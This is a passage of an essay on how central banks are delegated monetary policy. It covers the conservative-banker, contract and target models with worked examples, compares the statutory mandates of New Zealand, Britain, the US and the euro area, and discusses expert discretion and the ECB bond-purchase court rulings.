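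Svensson (1995), in *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts*, which appeared in final form in 1997, reached the same result without a penalty. The government gives the banker an inflation target that is below the best rate by the amount of the bias. In the model, this means replacing π² in the banker's loss with (π + λk)². Multiplying out the square gives

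½(π + λk)² = ½π² + λkπ + ½λ²k²

The middle term is Walsh's penalty, and the last is a constant that doesn't affect any decision. Average inflation is therefore zero and the expected loss is again 3.

If the best rate of inflation is 2%, the target in this example would be 0%, and inflation would average two points above it. Svensson accepts that inflation may exceed such targets on average and that people may not fully believe them, but he thinks they are much easier to put into practice than contracts. However, they seem awkward to defend in public, because a governor would have to explain to parliament each year why inflation was above a target that parliament had chosen expecting it to be exceeded.

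As McCallum pointed out, Walsh's contract has a weakness because a government that wants more inflation has no wish to penalise the central banker for it. Rogoff's conservative banker is less vulnerable to this problem, since nobody has to enforce the banker's own dislike of inflation. The arrangement only requires that the government cannot replace the banker quickly.

### Why a conservative may still help

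Rogoff's banker looks second best on these numbers, with a loss of 3.47 against 3. Herrendorf and Lockwood (1997), in *Rogoff's "conservative" central banker restored*, found a reason to appoint one even when the government can also use contracts and targets. They start from the fact that wage bargainers often know something about a supply shock before they sign. For example, the price of oil may already have jumped when a union begins its pay talks.

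In a simple version that fits the model used here, the shock has a part θ (theta) that people know about before they agree wages and a part η (eta) that comes later. People expect inflation of λ(k − θ), because they know that a bad θ will tempt the banker to inflate more. The inflation bias therefore changes from year to year. A fixed penalty of λk removes the average bias but leaves −λθ, which makes inflation vary without affecting output, since wages already allow for it.

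The government could solve this with a penalty that changes with θ, but then the contract would have to say how to measure θ. If it can't, a conservative banker helps, because the remaining variation in inflation is λ̂θ instead of λθ. Let F be the variance of the foreseen part and U the variance of the unforeseen part. With the fixed penalty reset to λ̂k to match the new banker, the best weight satisfies

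λ̂F = U(λ − λ̂)/(1 + λ̂)³

This is Rogoff's condition again, with F in place of k². If each part of the shock has a variance of 2, the best λ̂ is again about 0.31. With a fixed penalty, the expected loss is 4.5 if the banker shares society's preferences and 3.73 if the banker is conservative. A penalty that changes with θ lowers it to 3.5, so appointing a conservative banker under a fixed penalty achieves most of the same reduction with a simpler contract.

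Persson and Tabellini (2024), in *Optimal Contracts and Inflation Targets Revisited*, doubt that outsiders can verify enough to make such a contract feasible. In their version θ is the normal level of output, which economists can estimate only with a model, and different models give different estimates. A central bank that disliked its penalty could always produce another estimate. When the contract can't depend on the shocks, the best one adds a penalty that grows with the square of the distance between inflation and its target. This penalty should be harsher when normal output varies a lot, and milder when the central bank must deal with large unforeseen shocks. It can't fully reproduce the best policy, because it reduces useful movements in inflation along with useless ones.

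Svensson reached a related result for economies where a recession this year also raises unemployment next year. In such economies, a constant inflation target removes only the average inflation bias. To match the best rule, the government needs both a target that changes with economic conditions and a banker who is conservative in Rogoff's sense. Appointing a conservative banker is therefore a poor substitute for a perfect contract, but it helps when the contract is imperfect, as any contract a legislature could write probably would be.

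### Finding a conservative and keeping one

The government doesn't have to find exactly the right person. In the original example, any λ̂ between 0.1 and 0.6 gives a loss below 3.8, compared with 5 for an ordinary banker. It would be enough to tell candidates who worry a good deal about inflation from those who don't, and a government can do that from their past votes and speeches.

The public also has to recognise that the banker is conservative, which is harder. Suppose the government appoints the best conservative, but people think the new governor is an ordinary one and still expect inflation of 2. In a year without a shock, the governor chooses inflation of just under 1, output falls about 1% below normal, and the loss is about 5.1, compared with 4 under an ordinary banker. The appointment makes things worse until people change their minds, which they may do only after a recession.

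What candidates say may not be enough to persuade people that they are conservative. If a government is known to want a conservative central banker, everyone who wants the job has a reason to sound like one. The government may also prefer someone who only sounds conservative, since it would gain from surprise inflation once wages are fixed. In Debelle and Fischer's comparison of countries, appointment rules made no significant difference, so the comparison gives no reason to rely on selection alone.

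Muscatelli (1998), in *Inflation Contracts and Inflation Targets Under Uncertainty*, modelled uncertainty about the central bank's preferences to explain why it may be better not to delegate at all. If the government does delegate, less flexible targets may be appropriate, and it may need to combine a contract or target with a conservative banker.

Setting the right contract also requires knowing the banker's preferences. In the original example, the right penalty for someone with society's preferences is 2 per point. If the appointee has a λ̂ of 0.5, the same penalty leads to average inflation of −1, when zero is best. Walsh points out in his survey of the field, *Recent Central-Bank Reforms and the Role of Price Stability*, that the best contract is no longer a simple function of inflation if the central bank doesn't share society's preferences. Persson and Tabellini openly assume that,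 without a contract, the central bank wants exactly what society wants and needs correcting only because it can't commit itself.

A banker's preferences can also change in office. It would be good if new governors lost the temptation to inflate, as Blinder's colleagues may have done, but nothing in Rogoff's argument limits how far their preferences can shift. A governor who spends ten years among people who think mainly about inflation may come to care very little about unemployment, and in the example the loss rises towards 4 as λ̂ falls to zero. Political pressure, such as Nixon put on Burns, could also shift a governor's preferences the other way. A long term of office protects against that pressure, but it also keeps a badly chosen governor in place for longer.

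### When inflation is too low

For much of the time between the 2008 crisis and the pandemic, many central banks were trying to raise inflation. Their policy rates were near zero, and they couldn't cut them much further. People's willingness to borrow depends on the policy rate minus expected inflation, so a central bank in that position would like people to expect higher inflation. Persson and Tabellini show that a central bank that decides year by year will neglect this. People foresee that it will keep inflation low once the economy recovers, and their low expectations deepen the slump.

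When this problem is combined with the usual temptation to inflate, average inflation can be too high or too low, so the best contract may have to reward the banker for inflation. In a rough calculation where the best rate of inflation is 2% and the policy rate is stuck at zero a quarter of the time, the target for the remaining years should be about 2.5%. The penalty for inflation disappears when the ordinary inflation bias is about 0.6 percentage points, and below that it should become a reward.

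The danger of low inflation is a serious objection to a banker who simply wants less inflation than everyone else, but a weaker one to Rogoff's conservative, who cares about the distance from the best rate in either direction. Rogoff's condition contains k², so it is the same whether k is 2 or −2. If k were negative, a possibility Rogoff mentions, an ordinary banker would produce too little inflation on average, and a conservative would come closer to the best rate. A Walsh penalty or a Svensson target set for the wrong sign of k would make the error worse.

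Even if the government only overestimates the temptation, a contract is the riskier choice. Suppose it believes k is 2 when k is really zero. A banker with society's preferences and no contract would then produce an expected loss of 1, the lowest possible. A conservative with λ̂ of 0.31 would raise the loss to 1.28 by responding too weakly to shocks. A penalty of 2 per point of inflation would raise it to 3, since average inflation would be −2. Contracts and lowered targets reach the lowest loss only when the government knows how large the temptation is, whereas an unnecessary conservative adds fairly little to the loss.

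The size of the temptation today is uncertain. Persson and Tabellini suggest that central banks may have learned that chasing very high output leads to inflation, which would put k near zero. But in *Monetary Policy without Commitment*, Afrouzi, Halac and colleagues use a modern model of price-setting to show that a central bank that can't commit itself allows higher long-run inflation after a lasting rise in the labour wedge, the gap that taxes and market power create between what extra work is worth and what people receive for it. Inflation overshoots its new level before slowly falling back, and the loss compared with inflation targeting is large. This is a reason to keep some protection against the old problem, though a result from a model doesn't show how actual central bankers behave.

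### A conservative banker and a narrow mandate

Legislatures pass laws that tell the central bank to pursue stable prices, and rarely say that they want a central banker who disagrees with the public. Persson and Tabellini interpret Rogoff's proposal as an independent central bank with a mandate that stresses inflation. Rogoff's later account partly supports them. He describes the conservative banker as one example in a paper that was mainly about the subject of its title, how firmly a central bank should commit to a target, whether for inflation, the money supply or total spending. The bank should give the target a large but finite weight, so that it has room to respond to events.

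In the model, a mandate can have the same effect as appointing a conservative banker. If a banker with society's preferences also faces a penalty of ½τπ², where τ (tau) sets the size of the penalty for missing the inflation target, the banker behaves like someone who puts a weight of λ/(1 + τ) on output. With λ equal to 1, a τ of about 2.2 gives a weight of 0.31, which is the weight of Rogoff's ideal conservative, so the two bankers would set the same interest rates.

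A mandate applies to whoever holds the job, so the legislature doesn't have to judge what candidates privately care about, and the goal stays the same when the governor changes. The public can also read the mandate, which helps them know what inflation to expect. But a mandate works only if missing the target has consequences for the banker, such as losing reappointment under a contract like New Zealand's or facing public criticism from economists whose opinion they value. Persson and Tabellini note that Rogoff didn't study how to hold his banker accountable. He had less need to, because a truly conservative banker would keep inflation low even if nobody was checking.

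A governor's preferences still matter under a mandate, because the law can't specify the response to every shock. Two governors with the same 2% target may disagree about how quickly to bring inflation back to it after a jump in energy prices, and the one who dislikes inflation more will accept more unemployment to get there sooner. A legislature that wants to leave less to the governor's preferences has to write more into the law, including which measure of inflation the target uses and how far inflation may stray from it.

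## How statutes set a central bank's target

The laws governing monetary policy in New Zealand, Britain, the United States and the euro area all mention stable prices, but none specifies a numerical inflation target. A minister sets the number in New Zealand and Britain, while the central banks of the United States and the euro area chose their own. The laws also differ in what other goals they include, which goal comes first and how hard they are to change.

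### New Zealand

The *Reserve Bank of New Zealand Act 1989* gave the country's central bank a single goal for monetary policy, "stability in the general level of prices". The Reserve Bank of New Zealand claims that this was the first law to make stable prices a central bank's primary function. West Germany had made the Bundesbank responsible for safeguarding its currency in 1957, so the claim depends on what counts as making stable prices the primary function. Because the goal was stability, the New Zealand bank also had to prevent falling prices, although the main worry in 1989 was rising ones.

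Under New Zealand's Reserve Bank Act of 1989, the finance minister had to agree on written policy targets with a prospective governor before appointing them, publish the targets in the official gazette and lay them before parliament. The minister and governor could later change the targets only by agreement. The governor had a personal duty to keep the bank's actions consistent with the targets, and the minister could have the governor removed for "inadequate" performance in meeting them. This resembles Walsh's contract, except that Walsh proposed a small penalty for each point of inflation, while the Act had one large penalty, dismissal. Dismissal depended on the minister's judgement, since a governor might perform well and still miss the target because of an oil shock.

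The minister and the governor signed the first of these documents, called Policy Targets Agreements, on 2 March 1990. It provided for a steady fall in inflation, excluding the direct effect of a July 1989 sales tax rise, and for a projected path for inflation over the following five years, according to the New Zealand Gazette's *Education and Finance Notices*. After a change of government, a second agreement gave the bank until the year ending December 1993 to achieve stable prices, according to the Gazette's *Government Appointments and Policy Agreement* (1991). The early agreements defined stable prices as inflation of 0 to 2%. The range became 0 to 3% in 1996 and 1 to 3% in 2002.

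The wording around the number also changed. Scoop's *Policy Targets Agreement*, which replaced one from December 1997, describes price stability as the way monetary policy contributes most to growth and employment. The New Zealand Gazette's *Policy Targets Agreement* (2009) follows the statutory goal with a statement of the government's own economic objective. Governments of both main parties could therefore change the number and the tone without amending the statutory goal.

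A Labour-led government amended the 1989 Act in December 2018. According to the encyclopedia article *Reserve Bank of New Zealand*, the new law put "maximum sustainable employment" alongside price stability and gave rate decisions to a committee. The New Zealand Parliament's *Reserve Bank of New Zealand Act 2021* then replaced the 1989 Act. Under the 2021 Act, the minister sets the committee's operational objectives in a document called a remit and doesn't need the governor's agreement. The earlier arrangement was a contract, which suited a bank where one person made the decisions, because it is hard to say who has performed inadequately when seven people vote four to three.

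The employment goal lasted five years. A new National-led government took office in late November 2023, and by 20 December parliament had removed the goal from the Act. The Reserve Bank of New Zealand's *Monetary Policy Remit amended* (2023) announced a matching change to the remit, which kept the inflation target at 1 to 3% with a focus on the 2% midpoint.

### Britain

For more than 300 years, the Bank of England's governing laws said little about what it should achieve, as Salib and Ghazaleh (2025) recount in *The Bank of England's statutory monetary policy objectives*. Section 11 of the *Bank of England Act 1998* is still only one sentence. It requires the Bank to keep prices stable and, "subject to that", to support the government's economic policy, including its aims for growth and jobs.

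The words "subject to that" in the Bank of England Act 1998 rank the Bank's goals. The Bank may support the government's aims for growth only where this doesn't endanger price stability, so it can't accept slightly less price stability in return for much more growth. In practice the ranking is less strict than it looks, because the Act doesn't say how quickly the Bank must bring inflation back to target, and the Bank can spare some jobs by doing so more slowly.

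Under section 12, the Treasury may specify by notice what price stability consists of and what the government's economic policy is, and it must do both at least once a year. It must publish the notice and lay a copy before Parliament. The government therefore defines both goals, and a new government can change the content of the second without new legislation. In 2003 the Treasury used this power to change the inflation target from 2.5% on an index that excluded mortgage interest to 2% on the consumer price index.

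Salib and Ghazaleh find the objectives "remarkably resilient" over 25 years and attribute this partly to their flexible wording. But wording flexible enough to fit every crisis may have placed few limits on the central bank.

### The United States

In the 1970s many members of Congress worried more about unemployment than about the Fed's independence. At a hearing in 1976, Senator Hubert Humphrey complained that the Employment Act of 1946 had been "conveniently ignored". According to the Richmond Fed (2011), one of the Fed's regional banks, he wanted explicit employment goals, government jobs for people if the country missed those goals, and a larger role for the president in monetary policy. Congress chose something milder, largely copied from a resolution it had already passed.

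The Fed's statutory mandate, reproduced in the Federal Reserve's *Section 2A. Monetary policy objectives*, dates from 1977. It requires the Fed to keep the growth of money and credit in line with the economy's long-run potential, to serve three goals: "maximum employment, stable prices, and moderate long-term interest rates". Read literally, this is an instruction about how fast money should grow, and the goals are its purpose. The Fed now works mainly through short-term interest rates, and the debate is almost entirely about the goals. Congress amended the section in 1978, 1988 and 2000, according to the U.S. Code's *Maintenance of long run growth of monetary and credit aggregates* (2021), but kept all three goals.

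People call the Federal Reserve's mandate a dual mandate, although the statute lists three goals: maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates. The Federal Reserve's *Monetary Policy* explains that long-term interest rates settle at moderate levels when prices are stable and people who want work can find it, so meeting the first two goals also achieves the third. The statute doesn't rank those two goals or set numerical targets for them.

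In 2012 the Fed set an inflation target of 2% a year, measured by the price index for personal consumption expenditures. It declined to set a number for employment on the ground that maximum employment "is not directly measurable" and depends largely on things other than monetary policy, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Reserve's Mandate* (2026) explains. Congress put the two goals side by side, but the Fed made the employment goal depend on the price goal by defining maximum employment as the highest level the economy can sustain "in a context of price stability". This removes part of the conflict between them by definition, because a level of employment that pushes up inflation is above the maximum.

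The Fed has since revised its interpretation twice. In its strategy statement of August 2020, the FOMC planned to let inflation run moderately above 2% for a time after a long spell below it, and to respond to "shortfalls" of employment from its maximum but not to high employment alone. In August 2025 the committee dropped both ideas and returned to an ordinary 2% target, while noting that employment can sometimes exceed estimates of its maximum without endangering price stability. Where the two goals conflict, the committee promises a "balanced approach" that considers how far employment and inflation are from their goals and how long each will take to return. Congress had left that conflict open, and the committee wrote its own rule for it without needing a vote in Congress.

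### The euro area

Article 127 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union makes price stability the primary objective of the ECB and the national central banks. They must also support the general economic policies in the EU, provided this does not compromise price stability, to contribute to aims including balanced growth and full employment. Article 130 prohibits them from seeking or taking instructions from governments or EU institutions, and commits governments not to try to influence them. Article 282 states that the ECB is independent in exercising its powers and managing its finances.

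The ECB's objectives are ranked much like the Bank of England's, but no outside body defines price stability for the ECB as the Treasury does for the Bank of England. The ECB's Governing Council, made up of its executive board and the governors of the euro countries' central banks, sets the definition itself. In 1998 it defined price stability as inflation below 2%. In 2003 it clarified that it would aim for "below, but close to, 2%" over the medium term. In 2021 it adopted a symmetric 2% target, meaning that it considers inflation below the target as undesirable as inflation equally far above it. It kept that target in its June 2025 strategy review.

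These seemingly small changes affect whether the ECB has succeeded. By the Congressional Research Service's figures, euro-area inflation averaged 1.7% a year from 2000 to 2020, which satisfies the 1998 definition and arguably the 2003 aim but falls short of the 2021 target. A body that writes its own target can also change the standard by which others judge it. The ECB made its standard harder to meet, so there is little evidence that it changed the target to make its own job easier.

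### What it takes to change the terms

The table compares the four regimes in 2026, leaving aside emergency powers except for New Zealand's temporary orders.

| | Who sets the goal | Who sets the number | How the goals rank | What it takes to change them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | Parliament, though ministers can substitute another goal for up to 12 months at a time | The finance minister: 1–3%, with a focus on 2% | Price stability is the only economic objective | An act of parliament for the goal, a new remit for the number |
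| Britain | Parliament | The Treasury: 2% | Price stability first, then the government's economic policy | An act of Parliament for the goal, a published notice for the number |
| United States | Congress | The Fed: 2%, with no number for employment | No ranking in the law | An act of Congress for the goals, a decision by the FOMC for the number |
| Euro area | The member states, by treaty | The ECB: 2% | Price stability first, then the EU's general economic policies | A treaty change that every member state approves for the goal, a decision by the ECB for the number |

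Rogoff's defence of delegation relied on legislatures being slow, but New Zealand's single-chamber parliament changed the central bank's goal less than four weeks after a new government took office. That change made the mandate stricter, so it didn't cause surprise inflation. A government that wanted to loosen the mandate could have acted just as fast, and a union that had signed a two-year pay deal would have had no chance to renegotiate.

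Britain's inflation target is even easier to change, since a chancellor could raise it from 2% to 4% by publishing a notice. Publishing the change protects people who have yet to sign a contract, because they can take the new target into account, but it doesn't help those who already hold long-term bonds or fixed pensions.

At the other extreme, a single government can block any change to the ECB's goal. This makes the promise of price stability very credible, but voters who came to want a different goal would have almost no way of getting it. Because the ECB also sets its own numerical target, it is probably the most legally independent of the four, even though its stated goal is narrower than the Fed's.

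### Three meanings of "narrow"

People often call a central bank's mandate narrow, which can mean that it sets few goals, that it sets goals outsiders can measure, or that it permits few tools. Lastra describes the "narrow" model of 1990 to 2007 as price stability pursued by a depoliticised, technocratic body with an inflation target. That description covers the number of goals and their measurability much more than the tools.

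A central bank's goals can be hard to count, because a mandate with "few goals" usually has few goals for only one of the bank's several functions. New Zealand's central bank has one economic objective, but its Act also lists financial stability among its main objectives, and the rate-setting committee must have regard to it. The Bank of England has a second objective that covers the whole of the government's economic policy.

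A single goal can also be impossible to measure. Bailey argued in April 2026 that a single number can capture price stability but not financial stability, because financial stability has many dimensions and success means that nothing happens. A legislator can compare inflation with a 2% target every month, but to judge whether a regulator has prevented a banking crisis, they would have to know what would have happened otherwise. The Fed's employment goal is somewhere between the two, because unemployment is easy to measure but the level at which it becomes too low is not.

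These mandates are least narrow in the tools they allow. The 1989 Act gave the Reserve Bank of New Zealand the rights and powers of a natural person, and the 2021 Act lets it do anything an adult of full capacity may do, provided that it acts to perform its functions. New Zealand's law thus limits tools mainly by their purpose. Article 123 of the EU treaty sets a firmer limit by forbidding the ECB to lend to governments or buy bonds directly from them, although it may buy the same bonds from investors.

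Wilkins rightly treats a central bank's tools as a separate question from its mandate. She considers the policy rate straightforward, but warns that bond purchases and emergency lending can blur into fiscal policy, the taxing and spending that belong to governments. A measurable goal helps a legislature notice when the bank fails, but it doesn't prevent side effects when the bank succeeds, such as higher house prices or losses for taxpayers. To prevent those, the legislature has to restrict the tools or require approval for the more drastic ones.

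### One goal or two

The argument for a single goal is that a central bank can determine inflation over several years but has no lasting influence on how many people have jobs, which depends on things like skills, taxes and demography. It also has one main tool. French Hill, the chairman of the House Financial Services Committee, argues in the committee's *Chairman Hill Reintroduces Bill to Focus Federal Reserve Solely on Curbing Inflation* that the Fed has been "stretched between competing objectives".

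Supporters of a dual mandate reply that even if monetary policy has "no lasting influence" on employment, its effects can take a long time to fade. The Congressional Research Service notes that in the Fed's model, tight policy can keep employment below its maximum for several years. A worker who loses three years of earnings is still worse off after the economy returns to normal. Supporters therefore argue that the law should require a central bank to take its effect on employment into account.

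In an ordinary recession the dispute hardly matters, because inflation is too low and unemployment too high, and a rate cut helps with both. A bad supply shock puts the two goals in conflict. In the model of the previous sections, with no temptation to push output above normal and a shock of −4, a central banker who cares only about inflation keeps it at its best rate and lets output fall 4% below normal. One who gives the two goals equal weight accepts inflation two points higher and limits the fall in output to 2%. The choice between these responses is political, and neither is a mistake.

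Central banks with a single goal give themselves time to return inflation to target, and they watch employment because it helps to predict inflation. On 28 October 2026, New Zealand's committee voted four to three to hold its rate at 2.75%, though inflation was outside the target range and the bank expected it to reach 4.4% in the December quarter. All seven members agreed on the outlook for inflation but differed over risks and timing. The law no longer includes an employment goal, but the minutes still refer to avoiding "unnecessary instability in output, employment, interest rates and the exchange rate", as reported in The Business Times' *New Zealand central bank unexpectedly holds rates, signals likely hikes* (2026).

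Evidence from other countries supports the same conclusion. The Congressional Research Service compares average inflation in the United States with that in three economies where price stability is the main goal.

| | 2000–2020 | 2021–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States (dual mandate) | 2.1% | 4.5% |
| Euro area | 1.7% | 4.2% |
| Japan | 0.1% | 2.3% |
| Switzerland | 0.4% | 1.4% |

Japan and Switzerland had lower inflation, but both had years of falling prices that they didn't want, so the United States arguably came closer to its target before 2021. Neither design has a clear advantage on employment. Since 2000, average unemployment has been lower in Japan and Switzerland than in the United States, and higher in the euro area. Four economies are too few to show which design is better, since they differ in far more than their mandates, but a large effect in either direction would be surprising.

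Concern about jobs can explain only the first part of the Fed's delay in raising rates during the inflation that followed the pandemic, which critics of the dual mandate often cite. Unemployment had fallen below 5% by September 2021, but the Fed didn't raise rates until March 2022, when inflation was around 7%. The Congressional Research Service blames the Fed's forecasts. In June 2021 the Fed's policymakers expected inflation of 1.6% to 2.5% in 2022, and it turned out to be above 6%. A committee with a single goal and the same forecast could have waited just as long. New Zealand's central bank, which had an employment goal at the time, began raising rates in October 2021, nine months before the ECB, which had price stability as its primary objective.

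The better argument for a single goal is accountability, because a legislature can ask whether the bank hit its target and, if not, why. With two unranked goals, and a number for only one of them, a central bank that misses on inflation can always say it was protecting jobs. But a single goal can also conceal a choice, since a committee that takes three years to return to target has given employment some weight without having to say how much. A ranked mandate like the British one seems a reasonable compromise, because the bank can admit that it cares about jobs and legislators know which goal comes first.

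Politicians in both countries are still arguing about whether the central bank should have an employment goal. In the United States, Hill introduced the *Price Stability Act of 2025* in September 2025 to remove maximum employment from section 2A, and his committee reported an amended version, the *Price Stability Act of 2026*, to the House on 24 June 2026. New Zealand's Labour Party promised before the election of 7 November 2026 to restore the employment goal. According to the Otago Daily Times' *Election race stokes investor fears on policy backflips*, Labour's leader called a dual mandate mainstream, the OECD warned against changing mandates too often, and Westpac analysts expected inflation to return to target slightly more slowly if the goal were restored.

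A preliminary count gave the three governing parties 67 of 131 seats, one more than a majority requires, with official results due on 27 November, according to EconoTimes's *New Zealand Vote May Lower RBNZ Mandate Risk, FXStreet Says* (2026). That result makes a change to the central bank's mandate less likely but doesn't rule it out. Twelve of those 67 seats belong to New Zealand First, whose leader, Winston Peters, favoured restoring the employment goal, according to interest.co.nz's *Winston Peters may seek to regurgitate monetary policy 'dead rat'* (2026). The Otago Daily Times reported instead that his party wanted a single mandate, but the central bank already had one.

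## What a narrow target leaves for the experts to decide

In *The Ethics of Delegating Monetary Policy* (2020), Jens van 't Klooster argues that central bankers made many political choices even before the 2008 financial crisis, because their mandates were too vague to settle them. He calls a choice political if it is a moral choice about an important and contested matter of public policy. His argument contradicts central bankers' frequent claim that the law settles the political questions and leaves them only the technical ones.

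Two of his examples show how much discretion central banks had. After Britain voted to leave the EU in 2016, the pound fell and the Bank of England expected inflation to exceed its target. The MPC could have raised interest rates to prevent this, but it let inflation rise because it judged that the alternative would have put 250,000 people out of work. After German reunification, the Bundesbank refused to let inflation rise, and Germany had a deep recession. Both central banks were responsible for stable prices and stayed within their mandates. An economist could defend either decision, but would need to appeal to more than the law.

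To separate the technical part of such a decision from the political part, we can ask whether two committee members who agreed on every forecast could still disagree about what to do. In 2016 they could, because one might have cared more about the jobs and the other about people living on fixed pensions. By this test, predicting what a rate rise will do is technical, but deciding how quickly to bring inflation down is partly political.

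### Choices that a 2% target leaves open

A later survey, *Central Banks* (van 't Klooster 2025), breaks the interpretation of a mandate into four steps. A central bank has to turn its goal into something measurable, choose a strategy, set the policy rate and then trade in financial markets to make that rate effective. Setting the rate is the step most like experts solving a technical problem, though even there the committee works with incomplete knowledge. The other three steps get less attention.

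Someone has to decide which prices the inflation target covers. The Treasury does this for Britain, but the Fed and the ECB each chose their own index. The ECB's index leaves out most of the cost of owning a home, so a boom in house prices hardly affects it. A committee that followed a different index would sometimes set a different interest rate.

The target has no deadline either. The ECB aims for 2% inflation over the "medium term" but does not fix its length, so when euro-area inflation stayed below 1% from mid-2013 until November 2016, nobody could show that the medium term was over.

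The choice of deadline largely determines how much unemployment the committee will accept on the way to its target. Burr and Willems estimate that in Britain, using the policy rate to lower prices by 1% would raise unemployment by about 1.7 percentage points at its peak. If the effect on prices is at the top of the range in their survey, the same reduction would raise unemployment by only half a point. Experts can estimate the size of the effect, but whether the reduction is worth the lost jobs isn't a technical question, and a 2% target doesn't settle it.

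Mandates also differ in how much choice of tools they leave to the central bank. The Bundesbank's old law listed in great detail the assets the bank could trade. The ECB's statute lets it buy and sell marketable assets and lend against "adequate" collateral, without defining "adequate", and its Governing Council can adopt other methods by a two-thirds majority.

A central bank that decides to buy assets must also choose which ones. When the ECB began buying company bonds, its purchases included those of the luxury group LVMH, the airline Ryanair and an Austrian gambling company. Van 't Klooster notes that oil, gas and car companies benefited from the programme and that sustainable energy was absent from it. Central banks usually defend such choices by saying that they buy roughly what the market offers and so favour nobody. But copying the market is also a choice, and it reproduces the market's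 faults. The ECB later tilted its purchases away from companies with high emissions.

### How mandates grew after 2008

Before the crisis, a central bank could do most of its work by setting a short-term interest rate. Van 't Klooster later listed ten additional roles for the ECB, including supervising banks, supporting government bond markets and helping to design and monitor rescue loans to governments. Other central banks had gone further in some respects. The Bank of Japan, for example, had become one of the ten largest shareholders in 40% of the companies on the Japanese stock market.

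EU governments passed legislation to make the ECB a bank supervisor, so elected politicians chose that expansion. But the ECB itself decided that its existing mandate covered bond purchases. By the end of 2018 it had bought bonds worth €2.6 trillion, mostly government debt, with no change to the treaty's articles on monetary policy. Only this second kind of expansion counts against the claim that a narrow mandate leaves experts with technical work, because the experts decided how far their mandate extended.

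Buying bonds on this scale, known as quantitative easing, raises the prices of financial assets and so benefits the people who own them. Van 't Klooster cites an estimate that the Bank of England's purchases made the poorest tenth of British households £3,000 richer and the wealthiest tenth £350,000 richer. The gap largely reflects how much each group already owned, and the purchases also protected jobs. Still, a finance minister who proposed a policy with those results would have to defend them in parliament.

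Van 't Klooster also doubts that central bankers have the right expertise for their wider role. In 20 developed countries between 1950 and 2000, 47% of central bank board members had never worked outside finance or the civil service, and those from finance preferred higher interest rates than those from government. These figures predate the wider role, so they don't show who sits on the boards now. His more general point, which doesn't depend on the figures, is that knowing how interest rates affect prices doesn't qualify someone to decide who should gain from a bond purchase.

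### The ECB's bond purchases in court

The limits of the ECB's mandate came before judges three times between 2015 and 2020. The first case concerned a programme that the ECB announced in 2012 but never used. Investors feared that the euro might break up and were demanding very high interest from some governments. The ECB said it was ready to buy those governments' bonds from investors, without setting a limit on the amount in advance. It would buy only bonds due within three years, and only those of countries that were following the terms of a European rescue programme and could still borrow in the market. The ECB told the court that the announcement alone had brought interest rates down, and nobody in the case disputed this.

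A group of Germans that included the politician Peter Gauweiler argued that the ECB's bond-buying programme was economic policy, which the treaties leave to governments. The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected the argument in *Gauweiler and Others* (2015). The judges called the ECB's mandate "tightly drawn", but the treaty has no precise definition of monetary policy, so they looked at the programme's purpose and tools. They concluded that it was monetary policy because it was meant to make the ECB's interest rate work properly in every euro country, and the ECB's statute allows it to buy bonds.

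The court accepted that the same purchases could be economic policy if the euro countries' rescue fund made them, because the fund has a different purpose. That makes the limit hard for outsiders to enforce, since the ECB announces the purpose of its own programmes.

The court held that the ECB must have broad discretion because it has to make technical choices, forecasts and complex assessments. Judges would intervene only if they found a "manifest error of assessment". It wasn't enough that other economists disagreed with the ECB's analysis, because monetary policy is usually controversial. In return, the ECB had to examine the relevant facts carefully and impartially and give adequate reasons. Pedro Cruz Villalón, the Advocate General who advised the judges, had said they should be cautious because courts lack the ECB's expertise and experience, according to the Court of Justice of the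 European Union's press release on his opinion.

The next case, *Weiss*, concerned a programme that the ECB did use. In March 2015 it began buying government bonds to raise inflation, which was too low, and by May 2017 the purchases had reached €1.5 trillion. The challengers said that buying so much debt was bound to affect government finances and the wider economy. In December 2018 the Court of Justice of the European Union approved this programme too. Its press release, *The ECB's PSPP programme for the purchase of government bonds* (2018), explains that a central bank can influence inflation only by influencing the economy, so a ban on measures with foreseeable economic effects would leave it unable to do its job.

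The judges in *Weiss* also found no manifest error in the ECB's definition of price stability as inflation below, but close to, 2%, so they applied the same lenient test to the ECB's reading of its goal as to its choice of tools. This supports van 't Klooster's argument, because a court that trusts the experts to define the goal isn't confining them to technical questions.

The German Federal Constitutional Court was less deferential. It normally accepts the EU court's reading of EU law, but its *Judgment of the Second Senate of 5 May 2020* (2020) makes an exception for a reading that is "not comprehensible" and therefore arbitrary, and puts *Weiss* in that category. The German judges objected that broad discretion for the ECB, combined with light review by the courts, would let the ECB expand its powers bit by bit. As the law firm Noerr's *European Central Bank's public sector purchase programme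 (PSPP)* (2020) explains, they also held that the ECB had considered only its monetary aim and not the economic effects, which included lower returns for savers and higher house prices.

The German court didn't find that the ECB was illegally financing governments. The ECB had three months to justify the programme, or the Bundesbank would have to stop taking part, according to *Successful constitutional complaint against the public sector purchase program (PSPP)*, a page by the German campaign group Bündnis Bürgerwille. The ECB supplied documents, the German parliament accepted them in July 2020, and the Bundesbank went on buying. Within days of the ruling, the EU court had replied that only it can rule that an EU institution has broken EU law, as European Sources Online's *BVerfG Judgment regarding ECB's Public Sector Purchase Programme (PSPP)* records.

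The two courts disagreed about how much the ECB had to explain. The German court's stricter demand changed the ECB's documentation without changing its policy. It also required unelected officials to weigh the interests of savers, tenants and homeowners against price stability, which is more political than anything in their mandate.

A lenient court has a different drawback. Van 't Klooster argues that officials who care about the distribution of wealth have to present it as a concern about prices, because only prices are clearly within the mandate. Their published reasons may then show that a policy is legal without showing why the officials chose it.

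### When success means that nothing happens

In the bond cases, anyone could at least check whether inflation was near 2%. Financial stability has no such number, which is partly why Bailey calls delegating it "a less robust contract" than delegating monetary policy. The instructions for financial stability are also less complete.

Suppose that banking crises occur once a century on average under careful regulation and once every 20 years under lax regulation. If the risk is the same each year, the chance of a decade without a crisis is 90% with a careful regulator and 60% with a lax one. A legislature could therefore learn very little from ten quiet years about which kind of regulator it had. A mandate to maintain "stability" also doesn't specify which crisis rate the legislature wants, and achieving the lower rate may mean less lending in normal years.

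Bailey adds that the politics of regulating banks differ from those of setting interest rates. A change in the policy rate affects almost everyone, so few groups have a specific interest in it. But particular firms are affected by a rule about how much capital banks must hold to absorb losses, and they lobby over it. They lobby harder as memories of the last crisis fade, which is when banks should be building up their defences. New rules for banks may also require changes to the law, so the central bank has to work closely with the politicians it is supposed to be independent of.

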